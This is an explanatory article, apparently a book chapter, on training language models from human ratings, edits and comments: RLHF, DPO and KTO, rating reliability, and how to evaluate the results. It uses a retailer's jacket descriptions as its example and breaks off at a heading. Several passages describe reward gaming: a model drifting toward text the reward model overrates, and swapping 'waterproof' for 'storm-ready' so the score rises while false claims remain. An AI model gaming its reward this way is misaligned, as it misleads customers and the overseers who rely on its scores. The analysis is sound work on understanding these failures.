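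Some useful comments don't belong in a general training set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. An AI filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback they found in real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Similarly, an editor may say that one description must be shorter because the banner is small, but it would be a mistake to shorten the whole catalogue.

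Developers can turn comments into yes-or-no ratings, but comments are easy to misread. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model trained to produce these ratings by copying a teacher model's verdicts. It was set to give no verdict when its confidence was low. In a test, it gave verdicts on only 30% of the reactions, and 92% of those verdicts matched the teacher's. A later version uses two questions instead of one, so that thanks for the effort don't count as approval of the result.

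Turning a comment into a number loses even more information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8. They propose training a model to produce each output from the request and the comment that output received, even if the comment was critical. Users then add to their request the comment they would like to make about the output, such as "accurate and concise". In pilot experiments, this matched or beat strong methods that train on scores. Most established methods, however, need a choice between outputs, a yes-or-no rating or a corrected text.

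### From choices to scores

A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same request, one of which a rater has marked as better. Developers can use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a new output. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed to produce a single number, the reward, instead of probabilities for the next token.

The usual formula for connecting rewards to choices comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If outputs A and B have rewards rA and rB, then:

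P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of -2 gives 12%. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose ten raters compare two jacket descriptions and seven prefer A, the one that says "water-resistant". The best fit gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred, so A's reward is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.85. With only ten raters, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% preference rate runs from about 35% to 93%, which corresponds to a reward difference of anywhere from -0.6 to 2.6.

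The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding five to every reward would change nothing. It also predicts preferences between drafts that nobody has compared. If A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, and B's is 0.85 higher than a third draft's, then A's should be about 1.7 higher than the third's, and 84% of raters should prefer A to the third. Real preferences may not be this consistent. If all ten raters had preferred A to B, no finite difference would fit perfectly. But a reward model uses the same weights for every pair, so fitting the other pairs usually keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

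The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score drafts no person has read. It also reproduces the raters' mistakes, so if most of them choose "waterproof" because it sounds better, that word will get a higher reward.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means training a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues introduced an influential version in 2017, in which people trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots by comparing pairs of short video clips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

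A model trained only to raise its reward could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually one that they have already fine-tuned on good examples. Training tries to maximise:

average reward - beta × distance from the starting model

To measure how far the new model has moved from the starting model, the developer divides the new model's probability of writing a given output by the starting model's, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the new model's outputs. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The developer chooses beta, the weight of the penalty on this divergence, and a higher value keeps the new model closer to the starting model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty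 keeps outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate and stops the model from giving the same high-reward answer every time.

The objective has an exact solution. If p0(y) is the probability that the starting model writes text y, and r(y) is the text's reward, the ideal model writes it with a probability p(y) such that:

p(y) is proportional to p0(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)

Suppose the starting model can write only two descriptions of the jacket. It writes the "waterproof" one 80% of the time and the "water-resistant" one 20% of the time, and the second has a reward 0.85 higher. With beta at 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the accurate description by about 2.3, so its share rises from 20% to 37%. The false description is still more common, even though the reward model ranks the two correctly. The accurate description's share is 58% with beta at 0.5 and 99.9% with beta at 0.1.

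A text to which the starting model gives zero probability would stay at zero, however high its reward. RLHF can therefore make good outputs more common only if the starting model could already produce them. If that model would practically never mention untaped seams, the developer may need to show it examples first.

Developers can't calculate the ideal model directly because they would have to sum the formula over every possible text, so they approach it step by step. The model writes a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle repeats with the updated model. Rafailov and colleagues call this process complex and often unstable, and it takes a lot of computing power because the model has to keep writing new text.

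### Supervised training on edited drafts

The simplest way to train on the editor's work is to treat her final text as the right answer. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer gives the model the original request and adjusts the weights to make each token of the edited description more likely. This training does not use the false draft.

The request must include the product record, and the examples should cover records with and without a waterproof rating, so the model has a chance to learn when each word is right.

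This method also trains the model on whatever the editor left unchanged. If she corrects "waterproof" but has no time to fix a dull opening, the dull opening becomes part of the right answer, and so does any error she missed.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use a single edit in training. The edited text is an example for the model to imitate. The draft and the edited text form a preference pair, assuming the edit was an improvement. Training can also try to reduce the amount of editing.

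The third use could mislead a retailer. Correcting a false "waterproof" in a sixty-word jacket description changes one word, while rewriting a sentence to suit the house style might change twelve. A model trained to reduce the amount of editing would be rewarded more for matching the style than for describing the jacket accurately. The retailer could give factual corrections extra weight, but its editors would have to mark those corrections.

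### DPO for preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective. Rearranged, that solution gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = beta × log(p(y)/p0(y)) + a constant for the request

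The constant is the part that nobody can calculate, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair. The preference formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-beta × (log(p(A)/p0(A)) - log(p(B)/p0(B)))))

For the jacket, A is the corrected description and B is the false draft. The developer calculates how much the model's probability of writing each one has changed since the start of training. If A has become more likely relative to B, the formula gives a probability above 50% that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability, with larger adjustments for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. With beta at 0.5, reaching 70% requires multiplying the starting odds of A against B by about 5.4, the same shift as in the RLHF example.

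DPO depends only on the relative likelihood of the preferred and rejected texts. Both could become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the freed probability would go to texts that no rater has seen. Supervised training avoids this problem by directly raising the probability of the edited text.

Misra and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries and emails. They used a language model to simulate a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. One version of the simulated user applied all the preferences in every edit, and another applied only some. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, then measured how much editing 200 new outputs needed. On this measure, 0.5 means about one changed word for every two words in the draft.

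| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Supervised training worked much better for summaries when the user made full edits, as would be expected if the model copies whatever the user left in place. DPO was better with partial edits, because an incomplete edit still shows the direction of improvement. But DPO did worse than no training in one of the four settings. Models trained with DPO, alone or in the combination, also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetitions from the outputs.

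The combination gave the best result for summaries but barely helped with emails after partial edits. All the edits came from simulated users and concerned style, so the figures can't show whether either method would reduce false claims about jackets.

### KTO for yes-or-no ratings

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for using reviewers' approvals and rejections of single drafts, which don't form preference pairs. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

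As in DPO, the score of an output is the logarithm of how much likelier it has become since the start of training. KTO compares this score with a reference point, which is roughly the average score of the outputs the model now tends to write. If s is the score, z the reference point and S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), training tries to maximise:

- for an approved output: wA × S(beta × (s - z))
- for a rejected output: wR × S(beta × (z - s))

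Training therefore pushes approved descriptions above the reference point and rejected ones below it. Because S levels off, pushing a description further helps little once it is far above or below that point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to models that don't write one token after another.

The developer chooses the weights wA and wR. If the retailer has 900 approvals and 100 rejections, it could count each rejection nine times as heavily as each approval, so the two groups have equal influence. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO. It could still match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good outputs. They also found that no single method was best in every setting.

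This makes KTO attractive to an organisation that already keeps a log of approvals, but the decisions in the log may not reflect the quality of the text. If an editor rejected a good description because the supplier postponed a launch, training on that rejection would make the model less likely to produce such descriptions. Training would also reinforce any error in a text that an editor approved after only skimming it. The retailer should at least remove rejections that had nothing to do with the text.

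### Current practice at Meta

Developers now often combine these methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained 15 versions from January 2024 to April 2025.

Paid annotators answered set questions about replies, ranked pairs and rewrote poor replies. The team removed pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to favour long or cheerful replies. It then trained the reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula.

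To train the chat model, the team generated several replies to each of many real user messages and scored them with the reward model. If the best reply scored above a threshold, it became an example for supervised training. This method is called *rejection sampling*, and a retailer could use it on several drafts of each product description. The team then used DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems, and finally ran reinforcement learning on new replies. It used a form of DPO for the reinforcement learning at first, then switched to GRPO, an algorithm that compares the scores of several replies to the same message.

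Meta also had plenty of feedback from its users, and it trained models to predict whether a person would continue the conversation within ten minutes, write feedback, or react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples in rejection sampling. The signals were too biased to use directly in reinforcement learning. A thumbs-up may therefore have only a small and indirect effect on the next model, even at a company that collects ratings from millions of people.

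Nie and colleagues wanted to make the characters more engaging, but no program can check whether a character is engaging. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic test of the answer. The retailer could do this for part of its problem, because the software that holds back drafts with an unsupported "waterproof" claim could also score drafts during training. Training against that error would need no human ratings, though people would still have to catch false claims that are worded differently.

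### Routes that leave the weights unchanged

A retailer can also use its editors' feedback without training a model. The simplest way is to add a rule to the prompt, such as one that limits the use of "waterproof". An editor can write such a rule from a single correction and check it by reading it. But as more rules are added, they may conflict, and the model won't always follow them.

The retailer can also store pairs of drafts and corrected versions. For each new product, its software adds the few pairs from the most similar products to the prompt. These examples can convey a style that is hard to put into words, but they make the prompt much longer, and the model has to infer what they have in common.

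Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, store a description of the preference behind each edit instead. They call the general approach PRELUDE and their particular version of it CIPHER. It works as follows:

1. A user edits a draft.
2. A language model compares the draft with the edited text and describes a preference that would explain the change, such as "short sentences, no exclamation marks".
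3. Software stores this description with a numerical summary of the request.
4. For a new request, the software finds the most similar earlier ones. The model merges their preferences into one description, which goes into the prompt.

If the user changes little or nothing, the system keeps the preference it has just used, because it seems to have worked.

Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Stored examples reduced it by about 20% for summaries but made almost no difference for emails, and used roughly three to six times as much text as CIPHER. The user's preferences depended on the type of document, and when the system tried to learn one preference for all summaries, the user had to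 edit more than with no learning.

The evidence from real people is thin. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on stored examples. Three people who edited outputs left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from a system given the true preferences.

The model might describe the jacket editor's preference as "cautious, understated claims", when her reason was the missing waterproof rating. Following that description, it would weaken accurate claims about better jackets. The editor can read and correct the description, which she couldn't do with a change to the model's weights. Gao and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks and may undo safety properties that the developer tested before release.

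### What a click does under the vendors' terms

Whether a rating is used to train a model depends first on who receives it. If a retailer builds a thumbs-down button into its catalogue software, the clicks go into the retailer's database. The model's developer receives them only if the retailer sends them, and someone at the retailer has to use them before they change its own prompts or models.

Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but if a business user clicks a feedback button in one of its products, the company can use the whole conversation for training. At OpenAI, the owner of the business account has to turn on sharing first.

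These terms allow the companies to train on the data but don't commit them to it. A developer may discard a rating, use it only to evaluate a model or, as at Meta, use it to help choose examples. Customers usually can't find out which. If the rating is used in training, it is one of a great many from people with other purposes, so the retailer can't count on the next general model following its rule about waterproof jackets. An editor who wants that rule to apply right away should ask for a change to the prompt.

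### How much data a small organisation would need

The small model in *Learning through Discernment* took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor, but it needed 47,800 written reactions. A small organisation is more likely to run short of good examples than of computing power.

If the retailer's model produces 50 faulty descriptions a month and the overall detection rate is 56%, the editors make 28 factual corrections a month. They would need about 30 years to collect 10,000, the number of emails in the experiment by Misra and colleagues. Style edits accumulate faster. If the editors change something in each of the 200 drafts they fully edit each month, they would reach 10,000 in about four years, but the retailer will probably have replaced the model by then.

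Misra and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, and a narrow aim such as using "waterproof" correctly may need only a few hundred. The examples would have to be varied, because three hundred corrections to text about rain jackets could teach a model very little about boots or tents. A preference collected for one product range may also be wrong for another, as the failed attempt to learn one preference for all summaries suggests.

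Most small organisations can sensibly start with a rule in the prompt, which needs only one example, and add stored examples or inferred preferences once they have a few dozen edits. Training becomes worth considering when a fault keeps recurring despite the rule and they have at least several hundred clean examples of it. These numbers are rough, and a short test would be a better guide.

The test needs data too. Suppose the retailer hopes that training will halve its error rate from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to check about 900 descriptions from the old model and 900 from the new one. It would need fewer if it tested the products whose descriptions most often contain errors. If the old model wrongly writes "waterproof" for 30% of jackets that have a water-repellent coating but no waterproof rating, about 120 descriptions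 of these jackets from each model would be enough to detect a halving.

The retailer should keep the test products out of the training data, since a model may do well on a jacket just because it was trained on that jacket's corrected description. The test should also include jackets that are waterproof, because a model that had only learnt to avoid the word "waterproof" would get a perfect score on jackets that aren't.

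## What a rating measures

A retailer that trains a model on its editors' ratings relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Raters can tell better outputs from worse ones.
2. The rating records that judgement.
3. Training on the ratings improves the outputs and not only their ratings.
4. The improvement lasts.

The argument fails if any premise is false. An annotator without the product record may be unable to judge accuracy, and an editor's rejection may have nothing to do with the text. A developer can check for both problems before training by studying the raters and their ratings.

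### Reliability and validity

A rating is *reliable* if the same person would give it again next week, or if someone else with the same instructions would also give it. It is *valid* if it tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. If five annotators all prefer the draft that wrongly includes "waterproof", and would prefer it again next week, their ratings are reliable but not valid as a measure of accuracy.

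Using several raters can make up for individual unreliability. Suppose five people independently compare two drafts, and each has a 70% chance of picking the better one. The chance that at least three of them pick it is 84%:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If each rater picks the better draft 70% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will pick it about 98% of the time, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose one pair in five contains a trap, such as a false claim that makes the worse draft more appealing. Each rater is right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs and 30% of the time on trap pairs, which still averages 70%. A majority of five is then right 94% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 16% on trap pairs, or 79% overall. Adding more raters brings the overall figure to about 80%, because a large panel gets nearly every ordinary pair right and nearly every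 trap pair wrong. Averaging also wouldn't remove a liking for flattery if most raters share it.

### Scores and comparisons

Many researchers assume that people find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen university students scored the translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared them in pairs. Some items appeared twice, so the researchers could check whether each student judged them the same way both times.

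They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Agreement (alpha) | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |

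Raters agreed with one another no more when comparing translations than when scoring them. They agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing, but the difference could easily be chance. The students who gave scores had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and scoring long sentences that contained only a few essential errors. An editor has the same trouble rating a well-written description with one false word. The students who made comparisons struggled when the two translations were similar or both bad.

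One practical advantage of scores is that researchers can adjust them for harsh and generous raters. They replace each score with how far it is above or below the rater's average, in standard deviations, so a 3 from someone who usually gives 2s counts as above average. This raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, and the 0.51 in the table also includes the adjustment.

The students' scores carried some information about quality, since training on them slightly improved a translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1, compared with 27.8 after training on the comparisons. Using only the eight most consistent scorers brought no further gain, although they agreed with one another much more. This may be partly because the researchers had to discard half the raters to get that agreement.

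The translation system is long obsolete, but recent studies have found similar patterns in people's ratings of language models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form, which is presumably easier to see. Raters can evidently have steady standards that differ from one another's, and averaging their scores hides this. If half the retailer's editors like short descriptions and half like long ones, the average may favour a middling length that suits neither group.

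Weak preferences seem particularly unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They often reversed their choice when they had first called an answer only "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where one answer was rated "much better". A retailer could also record the strength of each preference and drop the weak ones, but it would then have little evidence about small improvements.

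Raters sometimes agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Agreement depends on the task, so a developer can't assume that a figure from another project applies to their own.

Raters can agree perfectly and still choose the wrong label. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two people labelled AI answers as correct, incorrect or abstained. The instructions counted a reply as an abstention if it only asked for missing information, such as which team the user meant. Both raters labelled all 19 such replies in their shared sample as incorrect, so an agreement check would have counted them as 19 successes. The researchers found the problem by comparing the labels with the instructions, and then relabelled 247 replies across the study.

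### Star ratings on eBay

Shoppers' ratings can be harder to interpret than those of recruited raters. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and could rate the translation out of five stars. eBay collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and more than half the titles averaged five stars.

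Three bilingual experts then scored 1,000 of the titles. Their average scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), but these scores were a poor standard for judging the shoppers because the experts barely agreed with one another. Their kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.12. Three more experts saw 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and only had to say whether they agreed with each one. Their kappa was higher, at 0.45. By majority vote they accepted 42.3% of the ratings, mostly the high ones.

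In one case, shoppers gave the Spanish title for a bean seed product one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The original title lists three varieties, including "Purple King" and "Green Top Crop". The Spanish title leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one. The experts in the second group rejected the shoppers' rating, but a gardener looking for Purple King might well agree with it.

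The researchers couldn't tell what the stars measured, because eBay hadn't explained what each number of stars meant and a shopper may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole purchase. When the researchers trained directly on the ratings, the translations didn't improve, and training on randomly shuffled ratings gave the same result.

Searches were more useful. A Spanish shopper who types "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a result shows that she calls a lock a "candado", while the translated title might say "cerradura". When the researchers rewarded the system for using shoppers' words, the share of search words that appeared in translated titles rose to 68%, compared with 63% after training on the same titles without the reward. Overall translation quality was almost the same with either method, so the system learned little from the searches beyond which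 words shoppers use, but it couldn't have learned that from a star rating of the whole title.

### Missing ratings and hurried approvals

Most people who see an output never rate it, and those who do may not be typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose share of good outputs was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. Honest ratings can produce a gap this large. If 83% of outputs are good, the raw figure falls to 34% when people are about nine and a half times as likely to rate a bad output as a good one.

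The eBay ratings were biased in the opposite direction, so there is no standard correction. One method, post-stratification, divides the outputs into groups and weights each group by its true size. Suppose rain jackets get 10% of the retailer's page views but 60 of its 100 ratings, of which 24 are positive. Other products get 40 ratings, of which 32 are positive. The raw approval rate is 56%, but weighting by page views gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%. Weighting doesn't help if unhappy shoppers are also more likely to click within each group, because it adds no information about the shoppers who didn't rate.

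The people who give praise may also want something the developer doesn't. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Positive comments were rare. In the collection from a website where people test models against each other, many of the requests that led to praise were for something harmful, and the users praised the model for complying. A developer that rewarded every reply users praised would make such replies more likely. In ordinary use, people may thank an agent for work that has failed.

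Reviewers' ratings avoid some of these problems, because an editor has to decide about every draft she receives. But if she is in a hurry, her log will contain her mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the editor catches 70% of them but also rejects 2% of the sound ones. Her log holds 946 approvals, of which 15 (2%) are wrong, and 54 rejections, of which 19 (35%) are wrong. If haste cuts her detection rate to 40%, almost half of her rejections (19 of 39) are of sound drafts.

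Methods such as KTO can give each rejection extra weight because rejections are scarce, and that weight would also apply to the 19 good drafts. It would be sensible to have a second editor check the rejections before training, which is a small job with only 54 of them.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Careful raters can still miss what matters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked AI outputs for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked. The outputs were news summaries, how-to guides, and product descriptions written from a title and specification. The product descriptions are close to what the retailer's model writes.

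They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source lowered it much less, so training a model on the overall scores would have penalized those errors only weakly.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

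| Style | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Among cautious outputs, the crowdworkers reported more than half as many faulty ones as the researchers did, but among assertive outputs they reported less than a tenth as many. These figures exclude outputs in which the model refused to answer.

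The researchers' percentages are rough, because they checked 300 outputs in five styles, or about 60 per style. The 24.6% figure represents only about 14 faulty outputs, so assertive text may not really contain more errors than cautious text. The researchers also designed the experiment and admitted that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias would explain the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

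The crowdworkers don't seem to have been careless. In the first experiment they passed over 97% of the attention checks, and their agreement about factual errors was fairly good at 0.64, though it is easy to agree when nearly everyone answers "no error". They probably didn't have time to check much. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google while checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. They were paid £0.60 per pair, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

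First impressions also affected the crowdworkers' answers. The researchers sometimes showed them an output under a request it didn't belong to. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although they were supposed to judge the facts separately from relevance. They may have decided the output was bad and then assumed it was wrong too.

Combining raters by majority vote can make missed errors more common. Suppose five raters work independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that a jacket has no waterproof rating. A majority will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one of them will 83% of the time. Acting on any single flag also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 2% of sound drafts, the five together will flag about 10%. The extra false alarms are probably acceptable when the error is a false safety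 claim, since an editor can quickly check a flag against the product record.

The models in this experiment are from 2023, but a newer experiment had a similar result. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for errors in AI models' step-by-step explanations. Confident wording multiplied their odds of detecting an error by about 0.6, so someone who would otherwise catch half of the errors would catch about 38%. The effect was strongest for omissions. Confident wording didn't change how much people said they trusted the explanations or agreed with them, so a survey of trust wouldn't have revealed the problem. Hosking and colleagues studied ordinary outputs and used a different measure, so the newer experiment isn't an exact replication.

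The retailer could ask raters separately whether the product record supports every claim and whether the text is well written. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores depended more on specific errors if they had just checked for them, so the wording of the task affects what a rating measures. Raters also need the product record and enough time to use it, because the crowdworkers were asked a separate question about accuracy and still missed most of the errors.

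### Feedback in conversations

Researchers currently disagree about how useful people's written comments are for improving models.

Liu and colleagues took replies that users had complained about and had a better model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new versions of each, one from the original request alone and one that also used the old reply and the complaint. A reward model rated the second version higher only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

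They also trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten replies from each collection of conversations. Using the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. It gave worse results in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, and in one the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

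Some of the noise may come from using GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in conversations. In the hardest test, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out did contain some. A developer with a better way to find complaints might find them more useful.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the comments are useful but the usual way of evaluating them is flawed. They had two models revise replies from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Another AI model then judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

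| Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better overall. It chose the fixed version only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The revisions without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and the judge seemed to favour changes of style. AI judges were also worse at recognising a fix when the large model hadn't been able to find the problem on its own. If AI judges do have these weaknesses, the reward model in the earlier study could have undervalued the rewrites based on complaints, and the GPT-4 judge that scored its trained models could have made the same mistake.

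In tests with planted errors, telling a model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors it fixed by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. A thumbs-down might therefore be somewhat useful for revising a reply.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' findings call for caution because they tested only how models revise responses when they can see the feedback. They expect the findings to carry over to later training, but haven't tested this.

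Their measure also favours revisions that do what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. If a shopper wrongly insists that the jacket is waterproof, a revision that says so addresses the feedback but makes the description worse.

When the researchers checked the AI model's verdicts by hand, agreement was also low on real conversations, with a kappa of only 0.24 for 63 cases, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. For example, if the person and the AI model each said "fixed" 60% of the time, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 64% of cases, versus 52% by chance. The figures of 89% and 53% are therefore much less certain than they look. So is the finding that the judge chose the fixed version only 34% of the time, because some of those versions may not have fixed anything.

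The planted errors are better evidence that AI judges miss fixes, because people mostly agreed with the measure on those errors. When only the revision with feedback had corrected the error, the judge chose it 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. The judge was much more capable than the small model, which may be why it recognised more of those fixes.

A complaint may help a model fix the reply it refers to but be hard to use to improve replies to other requests. To find out, researchers could train one model on rewrites that used the complaints and another on rewrites that didn't, then have people check both models' answers to new requests for specific faults.

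## Whether trained models produce better work

To learn whether training on ratings improves a model's work, and whether any improvement lasts, the retailer must compare the model's work before and after training. Studying the ratings alone can't show either. Developers report many before-and-after comparisons, but they don't all mean the same thing by "improved".

### Three senses of "improved"

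A trained model may get *higher predicted ratings*, meaning that a reward model scores its outputs above the old model's. This is easy to measure because nobody has to read the outputs, but it is weak evidence of better work, since the developer may have trained the model to raise this score.

The trained model may do better on an *independent measure*, one not used in the training. For the retailer, a second editor could provide this measure by checking descriptions against the product records without knowing which model wrote them.

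A trained model may also get better results in use, such as fewer returns and complaints. Returns and complaints also vary with the weather and the season, so companies usually rely on an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results.

Reward model scores, editors' reviews and customer behavior can lead to different conclusions about whether training improved a model's work. Suppose editors' corrections train a model to stop describing jackets as "waterproof", and it starts to write "storm-ready" instead. The reward model scores the new phrase highly because its training data contains few objections to it, but a second editor finds as many false claims as before. Sales rise in the first week, and returns rise after the first storm.

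### Why a falling edit rate proves little

Many organisations would look first at the *edit rate*, the share of drafts that editors change, because their software already records it. Suppose the retailer's editors changed 40% of drafts before training and change 25% afterwards. If they change a draft only when they notice a defect, the edit rate is the defect rate multiplied by the detection rate, so it could have fallen because drafts have fewer defects or because editors notice fewer of them.

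| | Before training | After, if the drafts are better | After, if the review is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Edit rate | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Residual error rate | 10% | 6% | 25% |

Training has worked if the drafts are better, but if the review is worse instead, training has not improved accuracy and shoppers see two and a half times as many faulty descriptions as before.

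Review could quite plausibly get worse. Most edits concern style, so training on them mainly makes the drafts more fluent and the remaining errors harder to notice. To tell whether the drafts have improved or the editors are missing more errors, the retailer could have someone carefully check 100 released descriptions. She should find about 6 faulty ones in the first case and about 25 in the second, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

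Worse review would also harm the next round of training, because drafts that editors pass without editing are marked as good examples. Before the change, 10 of every 60 such drafts (17%) were faulty. Afterwards, 25 of every 75 (33%) would be faulty.

### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT and had people compare its answers with those of GPT-3, the model it was trained from. People preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Annotators who had supplied none of the training ratings had similar preferences, so the model had not just learnt the original raters' tastes. In tasks such as summarising a given text, its answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's, but its scores on some standard language tests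 fell.

GPT-3 was easy to improve on because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Developers now start from models that already have this training, so another round of ratings improves them less.

### Meta's AI characters

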